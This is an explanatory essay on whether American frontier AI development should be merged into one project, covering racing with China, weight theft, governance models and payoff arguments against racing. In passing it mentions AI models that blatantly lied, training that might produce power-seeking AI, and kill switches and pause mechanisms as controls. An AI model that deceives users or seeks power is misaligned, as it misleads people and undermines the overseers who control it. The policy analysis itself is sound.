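A single American project would have no domestic rival. Davidson and Hadshar think this would help less than it first appears, because teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could restrain several companies without a merger. A merger would also end any competition between American companies to be the safest.

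The effect on China depends mostly on the size of the American lead. A country that is far ahead can afford to slow down when its AI becomes dangerous, and a merged project could extend the lead by pooling the companies' chips. But China might respond by merging its own projects. In this invented example, the United States is 24 months from a dangerous level of capability and China is 30 months away:

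| What happens | United States arrives | China arrives | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody merges | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| The United States merges and works 25% faster | 19.2 months | 30 months | 10.8 months |
| Both merge and work 25% faster | 19.2 months | 24 months | 4.8 months |
| China responds by working 50% faster | 19.2 months | 20 months | 0.8 months |

If the United States and China speed up equally, the American lead gets shorter and everyone has less time to prepare. China might also try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

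A longer lead helps only if the leader uses it for safety. A government that justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to pause later. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar criticism of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 proposal that the United States build a healthy lead and spend part of it on safety. The proposal assumes that China would not attack while falling behind and that Washington would want to spend the lead this way. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

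### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies a leading model's weights gets most of the benefit of the work behind it. The research organisation RAND ranks protection against this on five levels. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, while level 5 is meant to withstand the most determined attacks by the best-resourced states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, put AI companies at levels 2 to 3 and doubted that quick fixes could get them to level 4 within months.

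A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them and closer support from the government. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the 2024 analysis illustrated the advantage with made-up numbers. If a thief has a 50% chance of breaking into a single project, and splitting their effort across three projects lowers the chance to 33% for each, the thief still has a 70% chance of getting into at least one. Three projects would be as safe as one only if the chance for each fell to about 21%.

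This overstates the difference if the easiest project to steal from has the third-best model. It also assumes that the break-ins are independent, which is unlikely if the companies rely on the same software.

Davidson and Hadshar replied that several projects need only be secure enough, not as secure as a single project would be. They expected the US government to be able to provide level 4 protection, and perhaps level 5, to between two and five projects. They also pointed out that a merged project might be larger than the companies it replaced. In their example, three laboratories with 100 staff each become one with 1,000. If each employee has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights each year, the annual chance of at least one leak rises from 26% to 63%. A national project could screen its staff more strictly, but it would have to cut each person's risk by 70% to offset its larger staff.

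The bigger concern is that a merger would make China try harder to steal the weights. Another commenter objected that a model is worth stealing for what it can do, so we should compare projects at the same level of capability. The merged project's weights would then be just as valuable to steal but better protected. The authors replied that the merger itself would be a signal, because putting all US resources into one project would give China more reason to think that AGI mattered above everything else and that the United States meant to dominate.

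Both points seem right, so a merger would probably do more to stop criminals and weaker states than to stop China. Better security keeps out attackers who lack skill, but China has the skill to continue and a stronger motive.

### Would a merged project be faster?

Merging projects would pool their chips, which should speed up research, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow it down. One commenter thought a merger would slow progress massively and saw this as the most important argument for it, because the world would have more time to make AI safe. Davidson and Hadshar had treated a slowdown mainly as a threat to the American lead. They found the commenter's argument reasonable, but didn't want a general loss of competence that would slow safety work too.

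Historical comparisons don't settle this. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb quickly, but the same commenter noted that practically no Western group had been working on a bomb before it. An AI merger, by contrast, would take over research that companies already fund heavily. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, investors in a single private project, Stargate, promised between $100 billion and $500 billion, compared with about $30 billion in today's money for the whole Manhattan Project.

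The commenter compared merging AI projects to nuclear fusion research, where most funding went to one reactor design and progress became very slow. Others replied that fusion had needed better magnets, materials and electronics. If so, fusion's difficulty led to centralisation, rather than the other way round. Either way, AI differs from fusion because its leading methods already work.

### The tentative conclusion and its critics

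Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that a single project would be worse overall because it would concentrate power. They hold this view loosely, and warn against being very confident that centralising would be good.

The guess depends on several judgements that could be wrong: that regulation can limit the harm from racing between American companies, that the government can protect several projects, that a merger would push China to speed up, and that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who puts that chance at 50% and expects regulation to fail could accept most of the analysis and still want a merger.

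One objection is that regulation strict enough to stop racing already amounts to centralisation, because a regulator decides who may train which models, when and how. The authors reply that they call development centralised only if a single project does all the pretraining. A regulator can block a training run without owning the resulting model, so several companies would still have powerful systems. This is a good answer to concerns about concentrated power, but it also means that much of the safety benefit of a merger comes from having one authority that can block training runs, which doesn't require a merger.

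The same critic argued that each extra project adds another chance of disaster. Davidson replied that one good project might help the others avoid it. That project could share a reliable way to align AI, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training creates AI that seeks power, or show that a careful company can still compete. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

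The critic doubted that companies would give such valuable knowledge to their rivals. The critic later added that companies had released models that blatantly lied and that customers had used them anyway. Davidson agreed that this was some evidence against relying on customers to reward safety, and said other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. He suspected that the balance would shift against more projects once AI could design weapons capable of ending civilisation.

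Considering how many projects there should be is more useful than choosing between one and many. A second project can check the first, but a sixth adds less protection and is still another company that might be careless.

### Four ways to organise development

A single national project would be the most complete form of merger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make one safer without endorsing the idea. The US government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets it control the distribution of essential supplies and require companies to accept defence contracts. By taking the computing power needed for frontier training, it could in effect ban such training elsewhere without formally nationalising any company, though lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this.

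Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject new training runs. Technical staff and leaders could each trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. These are stronger checks than most companies have now. But a president who wanted to win a race might appoint a compliant board or ignore the board's decisions, and no other American project could expose the problem.

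Nationalisation has supporters and opponents in current American politics. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that oligarchs can't be trusted with such a dangerous technology, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control.

An international project would divide that control between countries. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill drafts a treaty for such a project. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would ban frontier training outside the project unless it approved the training.

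Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches in the data centres.

The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block a major decision but not force one through. This would be a real limit on American power, provided that the US government couldn't seize the data centres on its territory and continue without its partners.

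MacAskill's model for a joint AGI project is Intelsat, an international organisation that countries founded to build and own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that it is a better model than the Manhattan Project because AGI would have mainly commercial uses. The comparison fails on security, because thieves could copy an AI model and run it themselves, which they could not do with a satellite. It also fails on ownership, because Intelsat set out to build a new system, whereas an AGI project would have to absorb companies that already sell frontier models. MacAskill has since become more hesitant about the idea, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment.

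A shared safety laboratory would require much less of its members. Developers would keep their own models but work together on methods for controlling AI. Rendall and colleagues think this could succeed even if more ambitious agreements fail, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. They cite the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. However, a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful to an army, whereas these locks don't make a weapon more powerful. The laboratory also wouldn't by itself slow any developer down.

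The remaining option is to license a small number of developers. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that companies notify the government before a frontier training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually obtain approval. Only companies that complied could buy large numbers of advanced chips. Auditors could look for secret training runs by sending puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't return a solution in time might be running unreported work, and the auditor would learn nothing else about its owner's business.

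Belfield would extend this abroad by refusing advanced chips to countries without certified regulation, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with nuclear technology. He points out that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The nuclear comparison is weaker once somebody has trained a model. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that AGI development takes place in commercial clouds, where it is hard to monitor, and that a single copy of the weights is easy to steal. Belfield accepts that his scheme would be much less useful if better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed, as they are already doing.

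| Form | Who controls the weights | Who may leave | Developers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The government | Companies may have no choice; individual staff can resign | Can't get enough computing power for frontier training |
| International project (MacAskill's draft) | The founding countries, each holding part | The draft sets no terms for leaving | In member countries, need approval for training above 10^27 operations; other countries that train without permission lose AI trade |
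| Shared safety laboratory | Each developer keeps its own | Any developer | Carry on as before, and can use published results |
| Licensed developers | Each licensed company | A company can stop frontier training and give up its licence | Can't buy enough chips for frontier training |

Licensing gives one authority the power to stop a dangerous training run while leaving several companies independent. It therefore offers much of what people want from a merger but concentrates less power, although each company's model weights would need separate protection.

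Davidson and Hadshar also discuss a hybrid in which one project does all the pretraining and more than five companies fine-tune and sell the results. The pretraining project would be banned from selling products or lobbying, which would limit its power. The hybrid looked more promising in 2024 than it does now, because fine-tuning can add a lot of capability, as it did with GLM-5.3. Companies that only fine-tuned could still race each other to dangerous abilities unless the rules also covered fine-tuning.

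### The case against racing to AGI

A merger aimed at beating China makes sense only if racing does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it doesn't, even for a country that cares only about itself. They start from the view that racing is always the better choice, then revise the payoffs:

| One country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

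The payoff is lower when both sides race because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war. Haste also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

Rivals can steal the leading country's model weights, train on its models' outputs or sabotage its data centres, so the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate. This lowers the payoff for racing alone, and a country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

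The revised table still supports restraint less than it seems to. Racing never does worse than holding back and does better if the rival races, so a country with even a small doubt that its rival will hold back has reason to race. The argument for restraint therefore also has to assume that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival has a 40% chance of racing if the country holds back. Holding back is then worth 1.8 on average. Racing is worth only 1.4 if it raises the rival's chance of racing to 80%, but 2 if it raises that chance to 50%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but the example shows how much the result depends on China's reaction, as it does with a merger.

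Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. If they are right, verifying that the other side is holding back could do more for American security than a faster project. They add that the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, is also a reason to expect that a race would lead to war between great powers.

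### What has changed since 2024

The United States now has five frontier developers, so a merger would reduce domestic racing more than it would if one company were far ahead. The evidence is mixed on whether regulation could reduce racing instead. Four of these companies have weakened their pledges to pause unilaterally, and no federal law limits how fast they may advance. But in mid-2026 the federal government restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks of each other, so it can restrain several companies at once.

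China's reaction is still hard to predict. Rendall and colleagues find that China doesn't obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were racing to superintelligence. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which a government set on winning a race would be unlikely to do. If there is no full race yet, merging American projects could start one.

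Better security can achieve less because Chinese open-weight models are close behind American ones. Protecting an American model's weights keeps similar hacking abilities from criminals only until a comparable Chinese model is released, which has recently taken four to seven months. A merged project could slow Chinese developers a little by refusing to sell access to its best models, which would prevent distillation, but everyone else would lose access too.

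A short lead also leaves little time for safety work. Even if a merger doubled a six-month lead, the United States would be only a year ahead, which is the low end of the extra time Amodei wants. A participant in the 2024 discussion pointed out that the argument for combining American and Chinese efforts is in one respect stronger than the argument for an American merger, because the US government can regulate American companies but not Chinese ones. Hadshar thought the two countries were very unlikely to agree to work together.

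Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the publication of frontier models' weights as a sign that countries are not yet in an all-out race, since a country in such a race would keep its best models secret. The Chinese developer Moonshot was still publishing weights in November 2026, though Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, criminals would find it harder to get powerful models, but American officials could no longer measure the gap between Chinese and American models by downloading the latest release. They might then overestimate China's progress and rush to merge projects in the mistaken belief that a race had started.
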